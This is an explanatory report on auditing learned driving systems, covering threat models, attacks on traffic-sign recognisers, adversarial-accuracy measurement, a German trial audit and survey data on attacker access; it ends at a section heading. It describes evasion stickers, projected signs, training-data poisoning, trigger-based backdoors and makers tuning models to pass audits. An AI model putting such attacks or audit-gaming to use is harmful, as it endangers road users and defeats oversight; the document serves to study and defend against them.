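# Why learned driving systems are hard to audit: threat models, incident data and tuning to the test

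## What it means to audit a learned driving system

A learned driving system is software that drives a vehicle, or helps a person drive it, and that its makers partly trained on recorded examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Some provide driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times. Others provide automated driving, in which the system itself drives within stated limits, such as certain roads or weather. An audit of either kind is a structured examination against stated criteria by someone who can report a failure. The auditor may examine the whole vehicle, one trained model inside it, the maker's way of working, or the maker's written argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

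Audits of learned driving systems are still new. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles to them in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*: auditors lack a realistic picture of the attacks they should test for, real incidents are scarce, and makers can tune a model to the audit.

### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide driving into layers that pass results along. Localisation works out where the vehicle is on a digital map and which way it points. Perception detects vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and signs in the sensor data, and prediction estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will go next. Planning combines all of this with the traffic rules to produce a path and a speed. Control then turns these into steering, acceleration and braking.

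Trained models are used mostly in the earlier stages of that chain. In the journal version of the paper, Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) judge that AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception (in which they include prediction) and planning, and a smaller one in control, where engineers still use many types of conventional feedback controller. Trained models are spreading in localisation, which traditionally did without learning, and in planning, which used to rely on searching graphs of possible paths or solving optimisation problems. Some developers train a single model end to end, which leaves an auditor fewer places to take measurements between the camera and the steering wheel.

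The example from here on is a traffic-sign recogniser, one small piece of perception. It takes a camera image of a sign and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop", "yield" or "end of speed limit".

If a programmer wrote a stop-sign recogniser by hand, the code would contain rules about colour, shape and lettering. An inspector could compare each rule with a written requirement and, after a failure, look for the faulty line. A trained recogniser has no such line. Its developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights of a network (the numbers that determine its output) until the network's labels mostly match the given ones. The specification may require the network to recognise stop signs, but its response to a faded sign behind a branch depends on the weights, and so on the photographs. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in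 Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's science service, attributes the difficulty to reliance on statistical patterns, which can lead to unexpected behaviour because nobody has explicitly defined the logic.

Engineers ordinarily write down the assumptions under which a system works and verify that it works under them. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that a trained model's assumptions are implicit in its architecture and training data, and that the assumptions about where the system may operate are implicit in the test data. If no photograph in the data shows a sign in snow, the developers have assumed signs without snow, even if nobody noticed. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex at the present stage. Further training also changes a model's weights,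 so if a maker takes a general image model that has passed its checks and trains it on traffic signs, the earlier checks no longer apply.

That leaves testing as the main source of evidence. Someone chooses inputs, observes the system's outputs and infers from that sample how it will behave on the road. The inference depends heavily on who chose the inputs and how.

### Four examinations that share a name

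A vehicle test treats the car as a closed box. On a proving ground, driving robots work the controls, positioning equipment locates the car to within about a centimetre, and dummy pedestrians, cyclists and cars travel on low platforms that the car can safely run over. Engineers then record, for instance, how much the car slowed before reaching the dummy. In the running example, a vehicle test shows whether the car stops at the stop sign, but not which label the recogniser produced. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, raises a related worry that a car can pass a difficult case because some artificial condition of the test changed, without recognising the situation at all.

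In a security test of a model, the tester tries to make the recogniser fail by working on it directly. The tester alters images of road signs or checks the model for tampering, and reports the errors. Such a test can expose a weakness that no proving-ground run would reveal, but it provides little evidence of whether the car as a whole would have come to harm.

A process review examines the company more than any one car. Reviewers ask how the maker collects its photographs, who can stop a release, and what happens after a customer reports a missed sign. The draft UN rules for automated driving require makers to run a safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and monitoring after deployment. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, that system "is subject to audit".

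In the remaining type of examination, the examiner checks a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The examiner looks for gaps between the evidence and the claims. For example, a maker might support a claim about European roads with tests of its recogniser on photographs taken elsewhere. The Joint Research Centre raised a similar doubt about systems whose developers work mainly in the US and China, because their data may lack Europe's multilingual signs and narrow roads.

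Who carries out each examination depends on where the vehicle is sold. Under European type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. Technical services (testing organisations that work for the approval system) conduct the tests. Under US self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the federal rules, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, acts afterwards.

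| Examination | European type approval | US self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle test | A technical service before sale; the European Commission and member states can retest cars already on the market | The maker before sale; the regulator can step in later |
| Security test of a model | No settled examiner; in practice the maker or a contractor | The maker or a contractor |
| Process review | The approval authority or a technical service, where the rules call for a safety management system | The maker, or an assessor of its choice |
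| Safety-case check | The approval authority or a technical service, where the rules call for a safety case | The maker, or an assessor of its choice |

The right-hand column reflects self-certification, which lets makers sell without approval from an outside examiner. The weak row on the European side is the security test. Kriston and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody assessed attacks on sensors at vehicle level, and that no scientifically sound method existed for auditing the decisions trained models make while driving. Fernández Llorca et al. want a trustworthy, independent third party to do this work, with confidential access to the model. Consumer programmes are separate from both legal arrangements. Euro NCAP, the best known in Europe, buys cars on the market and rates them by procedures it announces in advance.

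Both arrangements can now draw on a common text. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of the two instruments belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries that require "pre-market approval from regulators", according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Countries can apply the other through self-certification or national type approval, but only after writing it into domestic law, according to the security vendor AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Before the vote, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stressed that the US would need to take this legal step.

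The change of emphasis matters more to auditors than the legal route. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Auditors therefore rely more on process reviews and safety-case checks, and less on proving-ground runs, than they used to. The UN's working group on AI in vehicles is still drafting its terms and definitions, with a reference document due in June 2027.

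### Threat models, attacks and accuracy

A security test starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the sign recogniser, the attacker might want cars to drive past a stop sign, know only what the model outputs, and be able to change the sign but not the car. An attacker who can inspect the model's internals has white-box access, while one who can observe only its inputs and outputs has black-box access. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect real attackers to have black-box access because makers keep their models secret, but they want auditors to assume the worse case, white-box access.

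In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what the model's sensors pick up but leaves the model itself unchanged. Staff at the Joint Research Centre staged one by placing a sticker on a stop sign, which a recogniser then labelled "end of speed limit".

Poisoning takes place earlier, in the training data. An attacker who corrupts the photographs can leave the recogniser worse at signs in general. Damage of that kind tends to show in ordinary testing, and for this reason Fernández Llorca et al. think a poisoned model unlikely to reach production. They worry more about backdoors. A backdoor also enters through the training data, but the model errs only when a chosen trigger appears, say a particular mark on the sign. Without the trigger the labels are right and an ordinary test finds nothing. (Other attacks copy a model or extract its training data. They threaten trade secrets and privacy more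 than the driving.)

Testers express the outcome as two kinds of accuracy. Benign accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly when there is no attacker. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under a specified attack. For evasion one can write both down exactly. Let $f$ be the recogniser, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test images, $y_i$ the correct label of image $x_i$, and $S$ the set of changes that the threat model allows the attacker, including no change at all. Then

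$$A_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i) = y_i\,\}$$

$$A_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i + d) = y_i \text{ for every } d \in S\,\}$$

where $\#$ counts the images that meet the condition. To take invented numbers: if the recogniser labels 970 of 1,000 untouched images correctly, its benign accuracy is 97%. If some permitted change would flip the label on 600 of those 970, the adversarial accuracy is 37%.

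Benign accuracy does not indicate how a recogniser will perform under attack. Nor does it guarantee good performance on an ordinary day, since weather or traffic that differs from the test images can lower accuracy without any attacker. Adversarial accuracy is undefined until somebody has chosen $S$. If the attacker may cover the whole sign, every recogniser scores close to zero, and if no changes are allowed, adversarial accuracy equals benign accuracy. Even with $S$ fixed, a tester can rarely try every change in it, so the measured figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. A claim such as "this recogniser is 90% robust" is therefore incomplete without a stated $S$ and a reason for choosing it over another.

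### The three obstacles

The list of obstacles comes from a paper by Fernández Llorca et al. that followed an online workshop held by the Joint Research Centre on 29 and 30 March 2022. Fernández Llorca et al. describe the workshop as a gathering of 21 academics. In the workshop report, Kriston and colleagues count 36 participants and name 21 of them, fifteen invited speakers and six organisers, including people from a car-parts supplier, Germany's federal office for information security and the US crash investigator. A smaller group wrote the paper, and the obstacles appear in its security analysis, which was contributed by Kathrin Grosse, who had spoken at the workshop about attacks on machine learning in practice. The conclusions of the workshop report do not list them. The obstacles are the judgement of informed specialists, and the paper includes its reliance on expert opinion and its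 lack of empirical data among its limitations.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that realistic threat models are lacking because academics have published many attacks but real-world incidents are scarce. Without such models, they argue, auditors struggle to test the relevant attacks or to understand how an attack on one component would affect the rest of the vehicle.

The paper also treats tuning as an obstacle, stating that "[m]odels are often optimized to pass audits" and that the result is a gamed audit instead of a robust model. It cites no source for this in either the preprint or the journal version. "Often" is also hard to reconcile with the complaint, one paragraph earlier, that the field has little experience of auditing standalone AI systems. The journal version's conclusion is more careful about tuning, mentioning only the "potential for models to be optimized for passing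 audits", but less careful about incidents, describing their "scarcity" as an "absence". Elsewhere, the paper explains how tuning could happen, though not how common it is: a maker could adjust a system to react to the standard test dummies and leave it unreliable with pedestrians who dress or look different.

Tuning to the test means raising a system's score on a particular test without an equal gain in the quality the test is meant to measure. It can happen without intent, which is another reason not to call it "gaming". A team acting in good faith will drift into it if they rerun a known test after every change and keep the changes that raise the score.

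Each obstacle makes the others worse. With few recorded attacks on sign recognisers, nobody can say whether stickers, projected images or corrupted training data deserve the most attention, so $S$ remains a guess. Auditors then fall back on attacks that have already been programmed and published. Fernández Llorca et al. call gaming a pressing concern because public libraries hold a limited number of these attacks. Developers can download the same libraries and train against every attack in them, which will raise the recogniser's score whether or not it has become harder to fool by other means. An attack outside the libraries may then succeed undetected, in which case it adds nothing to the incident records and the next threat model is no better than the last. How much this cycle matters depends on why so few attacks are recorded. If attackers are active and undetected, it is a serious fault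 in the audits. If hardly anyone attacks sign recognisers on the road, much of the guesswork about $S$ does little harm, and auditors would do better to spend their time on snow, faded paint and branches.

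## How a security audit of a driving model is carried out

A security audit of a driving model follows a fairly fixed order. The auditor picks a component and its task, gets access to it, states what an attacker may change and by how much, chooses attacks, measures accuracy with and without them, checks that the attacks ran properly, and writes a report. Fernández Llorca and colleagues proposed most of this structure. Few of these steps are purely technical, because each requires a decision that depends on what real attackers do.

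### The component and the access to it

An auditor who chooses one component of a driving system to test assumes something about where attackers will strike. A traffic-sign recogniser, for example, normally receives its images from a detector, a separate model that finds signs in the full camera picture and cuts them out. An auditor who tests only the recogniser assumes that the detector works, and will miss any attack that keeps it from noticing a sign. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes another attack that this audit would miss, in which somebody projects a traffic sign onto a wall or shows one on an electronic billboard. The recogniser labels the projected sign correctly, so the audit records a success even though the car obeys a sign that does not exist.

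The tests required also depend on the kind of attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want auditors to check every production model for backdoors. They also want benign accuracy measured, even where nobody expects evasion, as an indirect test for poisoning. They would let the maker decide whether to test for model theft.

The next step is to settle what access the auditor will have to the model. White-box access provides the weights and also the gradients, which are numbers showing how strongly each pixel pushes the output towards or away from a label. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of "grey-box" arrangements between black-box and white-box access, such as seeing the probability that the model assigns to each label. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to the training data, source code, documentation and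 the developer's internal test results. The paper is about AI systems in general, and many of its examples are language models, but most of its argument also applies to cars.

The main problem with black-box testing is the number of possible inputs. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of its three colours, can take $256^{3072}$ different forms, a number with about 7,400 digits. A tester who can only submit images has to guess which of them might cause a failure, while a tester with access to the model's gradients can use them to guide the search. Casper and colleagues report that black-box testing is unreliable for finding adversarial inputs and backdoors.

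A tester with black-box access also cannot tell which part of a system produced a result. If the maker has placed a filter in front of the recogniser to reject odd-looking images, the tester can see that an attack failed, but not whether the recogniser withstood it or never received the image. This matters when the maker changes the filter, because the new one might let the image through. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

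A white-box audit is useful even though real attackers will probably have only black-box access. The model may not stay secret, since attackers can copy it by observing its inputs and outputs, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recovered AI components from data moving between parts of a car's hardware. An attacker with full access can also do everything that an attacker with less access can do, so a recogniser that survives a complete white-box search will also survive the weaker attacker within the same limits. However, a successful white-box attack does not show that anyone without access to the internals would have found it, so the auditor needs some idea of how often models leak before deciding how much the failure matters.

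Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a white-box attack poorly fitted to the model gives a false sense of security. They also warn that reliably detecting backdoors is still an open research problem, even when auditors have the model's weights, and suggest running several detection methods that rest on different assumptions.

Makers worry about handing over their models. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy its weights.

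### How much an attacker may change

The auditor now has to fix $S$, the set of permitted changes on which adversarial accuracy depends. Researchers usually do so with a norm, a single number for the size of a change. Take an image with $m$ pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let $d_j$ be the change that the attacker makes to pixel $j$. Two common measures are

$$\|d\|_0 = \#\{\,j : d_j \neq 0\,\} \qquad\qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_{j}\,|d_j|$$

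The first, L0, counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one changes. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everybody calls it one.) The second, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. An auditor sets a limit by capping one of them:

$$S = \{\,d : \|d\|_0 \le k\,\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad S = \{\,d : \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

An L0 limit caps the number of pixels that can change, so it permits sparse, drastic changes that resemble graffiti. An L-infinity limit caps how much any one pixel can change, so it permits faint changes across the whole picture. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a black sticker on white lettering might alter 400 pixels by nearly the full range, giving it an L0 size of 400 and an L-infinity size close to 1. A faint pattern that shifts every pixel by 0.02 has an L0 size of 10,000 and an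 L-infinity size of 0.02. An L0 cap of 500 therefore allows the sticker but not the pattern, while an L-infinity cap of 0.03 allows only the pattern. A good score under one cap is little evidence of how the model would perform under the other.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no scientific consensus on which norm suits autonomous cars. One difficulty is that a sign covers about four times as many pixels when a car halves its distance to it, so a sticker that alters 400 pixels at twenty metres alters about 1,600 at ten. A cap on the number of altered pixels could therefore permit the sticker at one distance and forbid it at the other. L-infinity limits are a problem because a cloud can darken every pixel by 0.2, but a tester who sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$ to cover clouds also permits intricate patterns that no cloud would cast. For lidar, which measures distances with laser light, Fernández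 Llorca and colleagues say that the limit must instead describe the addition of a consistent object.

Some measures are designed to match human perception, so that a change counts as small if people would barely notice it. But an attacker on the road may not care whether people notice. Drivers see defaced signs all the time and do not call the police, so a sticker in plain sight may suit an attacker well. A limit based on invisibility would then exclude the most practical attack. Settling this would require knowing how attackers weigh the risk of discovery, and published attacks are a poor guide to that because researchers carried out nearly all of them.

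### Attacks, accuracy and sanity checks

An attack is a method of searching for a harmful change within the chosen limit. An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser outputs anything except "stop". A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces a label chosen in advance, which makes it harder to carry out but more informative about possible harm. For example, a car will probably slow down if the recogniser labels a stop sign "yield", but it may not if the label is "end of speed limit". Fernández Llorca and colleagues want audits to include both kinds of attack. To choose the target labels, the auditor needs a view of what an attacker would gain.

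A complete search takes too long, so auditors trade running time against the chance of finding a weakness. They can also combine attacks. The invented recogniser from earlier labels 970 of 1,000 untouched images correctly. If one attack flips 500 of those labels, another flips 450, and both attacks flip 350 of the same labels, then the attacks separately leave accuracies of 47% and 52%. But an attacker could use whichever works on a given sign, so the auditor should count an image as correct only if it survives both attacks. Together they flip $500 + 450 - 350 = 600$ labels, which leaves an accuracy of 37%.

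Most auditors would take their attacks from a public library, because coding an attack from a scientific paper can introduce errors that make a model look more robust than it is. In December 2023, Fernández Llorca and colleagues counted the evasion attacks in the main libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had 41, Foolbox 17, SecML and AdvBox 10 each, and CleverHans 6. These counts overlap, since two libraries can implement the same attack. Only the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and SecML supported anything besides images. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give no separate count for lidar but note that fewer implementations exist. The figures are nearly three years old and have probably changed, since developers had worked on half of the survey's ten libraries during its last three months. Those ten were counted across a wider scope that also covered poisoning and privacy.

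A high adversarial accuracy can mean that the recogniser is robust or that the attack was badly run. Sanity checks help to tell these apart. One relies on the fact that a larger limit contains every change that a smaller limit permits. If $S_\varepsilon$ is the set of changes with L-infinity size at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; S_\varepsilon \subseteq S_{\varepsilon'} \;\Rightarrow\; A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon') \le A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)$$

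The true adversarial accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level as the limit grows. If a tester measures 78% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 83% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the search missed changes at the larger limit that it had found at the smaller one, so the tester has reason to distrust both figures.

Another check is to raise the limit to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which lets an attacker turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. The recogniser must then give every image the same label, so with 43 equally common kinds of sign its accuracy can be at most 1 in 43, or about 2.3%. If an attack at this limit leaves the accuracy well above that level, the attack is broken. A tester can also compare attacks that have different levels of access to the model. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one under the same limit, the white-box attack is not making proper use of its extra access.

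These checks can show that an attack did not properly search the space it was meant to cover, but not that the auditor left out an important attack or defined $S$ wrongly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues say that many published defences stop particular attacks but not adversarial examples in general. They also know of no comparable guidelines for backdoor or privacy tests, so auditors running those tests have less protection against mistaking a weak test for a strong model.

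The report should let a reader reconstruct the audit. Fernández Llorca and colleagues ask for the reasons behind each attack and norm, the settings, the benign and adversarial accuracies, the results of the sanity checks and the vehicle components involved. Casper and colleagues would add the auditor's level of access, because the other results are hard to interpret without it. A significant update to the model or a notable advance in attacks calls for a new audit.

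An authority cannot decide from this information alone whether an adversarial accuracy of 37% should keep a car off the road. That depends on how likely the attack is and what the car would do next. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* similarly warns cloud customers that the existence of an audit report does not by itself show that a system's robustness suits their application.

### The German trial audit

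BSI has gone further than most agencies in trying to turn these ideas into tests. It began with a sober view of the field in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a certification readiness matrix, a grid for tracking how well auditors can examine AI systems. The rows cover the phases of a system's life and its surroundings, and the columns cover seven qualities such as security, performance and traceability. Each cell gets a score from 0, where no audit is possible, to 10, where a full audit is possible. The scores drew on ten talks at a workshop in October 2021, and each cell shows the highest score that any talk supported, so the grid is an optimistic picture of the time. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored lowest. Traceability and risk management scored highest, since auditors can adapt methods they already use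 for ordinary software. Berghoff and colleagues set the scores by intuition and asked readers not to put much weight on them.

BSI then commissioned a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep from the car-parts supplier ZF, with the testing company TÜVIT also taking part. At the launch, a BSI department head said that such testing standards "cannot be developed on paper", according to eeNews Europe's *RD project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) dates the final results 15 December 2022.

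*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, which Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues presented at a conference in 2023, explains how the project took its 50 requirements from existing safety and security standards and reworded them for trained models. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Each has a rating for each of the four risk classes that carmakers already use, which depend on how often a hazard arises, how well a driver can control it and how badly it could injure people. An auditor can then select the requirements that match a function's risk.

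To try them out, the team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the current signs to the driver. They rejected three functions partly or wholly because attacks on them seemed unrealistic. They based that rating partly on how much literature or how many demonstrations of an attack existed, so the audit's scope depended in part on published research. The sign assistant had the lowest safety relevance of the last three candidates, but the team chose it because it was simple and cheap to test, which is reasonable for a first attempt.

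They trained the recogniser themselves, using ResNet-18, a common image network, and a public set of German sign photographs in 43 classes. They did not add altered copies of the photographs, as developers often do to prepare a model for bad weather. Because the model was their own, they were not testing a manufacturer's product and did not have to negotiate for access. For each of three requirements, they chose the parameters, described a procedure and gave a verdict. The last column of the table below uses the access categories of Casper and colleagues.

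| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error | Simulated heavy rain on 2,580 images; accuracy must exceed 90% | About 79% | Fail | Black-box |
| 7, with an attacker in place of rain | A digital attack using gradients, with a "perturbation budget" of 0.3 | About 21% | Fail | White-box |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data must be independent | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate sets, split before training | Pass | Outside-the-box |
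| 33: the model's decisions must be explained | Heat maps of influential image areas, 60 images per class | Most influence near the centre | Pass | White-box |

In rain, the recogniser missed the threshold by eleven percentage points. Sampling error with 2,580 images is only roughly 1.6 points either way, so chance does not explain the failure. Alagarswamy and colleagues chose the 90% threshold as an illustration, and say that a real audit would need domain experts to justify both the figure and the realism of the raindrops. They do not report accuracy on the same images in dry weather, so readers cannot work out how much of the loss came from the rain.

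The attack result is harder to interpret because Alagarswamy and colleagues specify neither the norm nor the scale of the 0.3 budget, and report no results at other budgets. If 0.3 is an L-infinity limit on brightness between 0 and 1, the attacker could shift every pixel by almost a third of the full range, against a model with no defences. An accuracy of 21% would still be about nine times the level of guessing. That is possible, since a budget of 0.3 is too small to turn every image uniformly grey, but a careful auditor would suspect that the search had stopped too early. If the budget uses some other measure, 21% may be unremarkable. The verdict of "fail" holds in either case, because a better attack could only lower the score, but for the same reason a pass at 92% would have been unreliable. The team regarded attacks in the physical environment as a larger threat and more important to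 test.

Requirement 30 is meant to prevent a recogniser from scoring well because its training data included nearly the same pictures as the test. Frames from one video of one sign, for instance, must not end up in both the training and the test data. The team also noted with approval that the three sets followed the same underlying distribution. This makes the test of learning fair, but if the source contains no snow, none of the sets will either, and the recogniser can pass requirement 30 without being trained or tested on snow.

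The pass on requirement 33 is the weakest of the four results. The team required decisions to depend on the sign's figure, its colours "and/or" its shape, but set no numerical threshold. Because the images are cropped around the signs, showing that the centre of an image influenced a decision is consistent with almost any way of reading a sign, including a bad one. The model that passed also lost most of its accuracy under attack.

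### What BSI has added since

The trial was presented as a first step. According to B2B Cyber Security, the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to run until September 2024 with the same three organisations and produce concrete test criteria and recommendations for the security testing of vehicles. The earlier plan was to run the tests on two driving functions.

In January 2025, BSI submitted a Technical Guideline titled "Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive" to the UN working party on automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Federal Office for Information Security*. BSI had described AIMobilityAuditPrep as a first step towards such a guideline. The subject and date fit the follow-up project, although the listing does not connect them. Judging by the title, BSI seems to have moved from a fixed catalogue of requirements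 towards a procedure for deriving them case by case. That would suit a field without an agreed $S$, but it would also let two auditors derive different limits for the same recogniser.

BSI's newest proposal, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), covers AI of every kind. BSI published a draft in July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August. According to the security consultancy usd's *A5* (2026), the draft combines criteria for trustworthy AI with a method for auditing against them. The method follows C5, BSI's existing scheme for cloud services, and ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. A5 could make the way examiners gather and report evidence more uniform. But the criteria published so far form a baseline module that isn't specific to any technology or application, so an auditor of a sign recogniser would still need another source for the size of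 sticker to test.

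## Why audit threat models do not match the road

Before testing a sign recogniser, an auditor has to make several assumptions about the attacker, including the size of the sticker. The auditor can check some of these assumptions, but others depend on people who have not attacked anything yet. For those, the auditor relies on published experiments and official lists of threats, which researchers and regulators wrote for other purposes.

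### What an auditor can find out

Security researchers usually describe an attacker by their goal, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding costs, because people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

An attacker's capabilities are the easiest part of a threat model to check. Anyone can walk up to a road sign, and an auditor can find out whether an outsider could alter the maker's training photographs by checking who supplies them and who can edit them. But a person could do anything to a sign from adding a small sticker to covering it with paint, and no inspection of the car or the company will show how far attackers are likely to go.

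An attacker's knowledge is harder to establish. The auditor can ask who holds the model's weights, whether the maker started from a public model, and whether the dashboard shows which sign the car has just read. A dashboard that displays the label gives every owner slow black-box access to the sign recogniser. It is harder to find out whether the weights have leaked, since a thief has no reason to disclose the theft. Fernández Llorca and colleagues know of no reports of models stolen from automated vehicles, but that is weak evidence that none has been stolen.

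An auditor can estimate the time and equipment an attack takes by carrying it out. That estimate applies only to the first attacker, because once somebody shares a working design, everyone else only has to print it. The auditor has to guess what attackers stand to gain, since that depends on their goal. Someone who wants to injure strangers would accept different risks from someone who wants to embarrass a carmaker, and would want the recogniser to make different mistakes.

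### Where published attacks have worked

Published experiments should narrow these guesses. Fernández Llorca and colleagues sort them into four levels of "concreteness", based on how close to real traffic each weakness has been demonstrated. They also list selected evasion attacks and selected poisoning attacks, with a level for each attack. The table counts the entries in these two lists.

| Level | Where somebody has shown the weakness | Published attacks | Incidents |
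|---|---|---|---|
| I | On a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as detecting faces | 0 | 0 |
| II | On a driving task, such as classifying traffic signs | 9 | 0 |
| III | On a test vehicle or a similar test bed | 2 | 0 |
| III–IV | Between the two | 0 | 1 (covering two events) |
| IV | On a car in ordinary traffic | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the eleven published attacks stop at level II, though the lists are a selection and the counts do not measure the whole literature. The nine include graffiti that makes a recogniser misread a sign, an added object that hides something from lidar, and lines on the road that change the steering output of an end-to-end model. One of the nine affects a system that controls traffic congestion, not a car. Of the two attacks at level III, one used altered traffic signs and the other used a backdoor in lane detection on a small test-bed vehicle.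 Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that most proposed attacks concern a single component and do not trigger complex behaviour, so even a reliable attack on a recogniser may not change what the car does.

Neither of the two incident entries appears to describe an attack. One is a crash between a Tesla and a truck. Fernández Llorca and colleagues list both the component and the sensor as "unknown" and the cause as "probably benign", so an auditor has no basis for designing a test. The other entry covers two events that practitioners reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 people by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022). In both, image recognition errors led an autonomous vehicle to plan a dangerous path, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

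Accidents can appear at level IV, the top level, because the paper defines it in two ways. The main text requires a reported vulnerability affecting a vehicle on the road, which could be an accident. The diagram's caption requires that somebody has used the exploit on a car on the road, and by that definition level IV is empty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also know of no poisoning incidents involving vehicles.

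The levels record where researchers demonstrated an attack, not how likely it is. An attack may be at level II because nobody has tried it on a car, or because somebody tried, failed and did not publish. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that an attack can also skip the lower levels and appear first on a test vehicle or in traffic. An auditor who picks attacks from level II, which has many entries, is therefore choosing what researchers found convenient to study. Some of those attacks may be practical on the road, but the list does not show which.

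### How much access attackers really have

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues examined whether the attackers in research papers resemble those that companies could face. They took the six attacks that researchers have studied most: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, copying a model, working out whether a particular record was in its training data, and inferring general properties of that data. Between April and July 2023, they put 43 questions to people who work with AI in industry, recruiting them through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and 201 of the 271 participants answered every question. The most important questions asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs to the model, see its outputs or inspect its weights.

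Some of the respondents' companies allowed the access needed for each of the six attacks, though this does not show that anyone has attempted them. However, the papers often assume more access than outsiders usually get. White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of respondents' systems and black-box evasion for 34.6%. Of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, yet 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Some attackers could instead tamper with public sources from which a company later collects data, so Grosse and colleagues also asked how much of the data came from such sources. Fewer than about 11% of respondents gave a share between 10% and 30%.

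Research papers and survey respondents also differ on how many inputs, or queries, an attacker may submit. The attacks in eight of eleven black-box evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, about 16% allowed any number, and 36.5% allowed none.

This comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works where the limit is 5,000 or where there is no limit. Respondents who allowed more than 1,000 queries make up 24.1% of the sample (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6), more than half of those who allowed any queries. About a quarter of the sample therefore allows enough queries for the attacks in the eight papers. That supports the claim that researchers are too generous to the attacker, but in a milder form than the 4.8% figure suggests.

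The survey is weaker evidence for vehicles. Only 9.2% of respondents, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Their results are not reported separately, and a percentage from so few answers could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. Grosse and colleagues also warn that practitioners can only report the routes they know about, so the real exposure may be larger.

A more basic difficulty is that the survey asked about access that companies give to outsiders, usually by letting them send data to a model, whereas anyone can put something in front of a car's camera without the carmaker's permission. If the driver cannot see the recogniser's output, the car resembles the 7.4% of systems to which outsiders could submit inputs without seeing a result. If the dashboard shows the label, the car resembles the most common group in the survey, the 32.8% that let outsiders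 submit inputs and see the results. Only time then limits the number of queries, and at one sign a minute, 1,000 would take about 17 hours. The 4.1% figure for white-box access doesn't carry over to cars either, because it counts models that companies leave open, not how often people extract models from cars they own.

The results suggest that auditors should test attacks that need very few queries, or none, alongside white-box attacks. Auditors should also ask where the maker got its starting model, because 48.1% of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further. Such a model could contain a backdoor even if nobody tampered with the maker's own photographs. The survey is not a good reason to drop white-box tests for cars. It also doesn't independently confirm that threat models are unrealistic, since Kathrin Grosse led both surveys and contributed the security analysis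 that named the problem.

### How the vehicle industry rates threats

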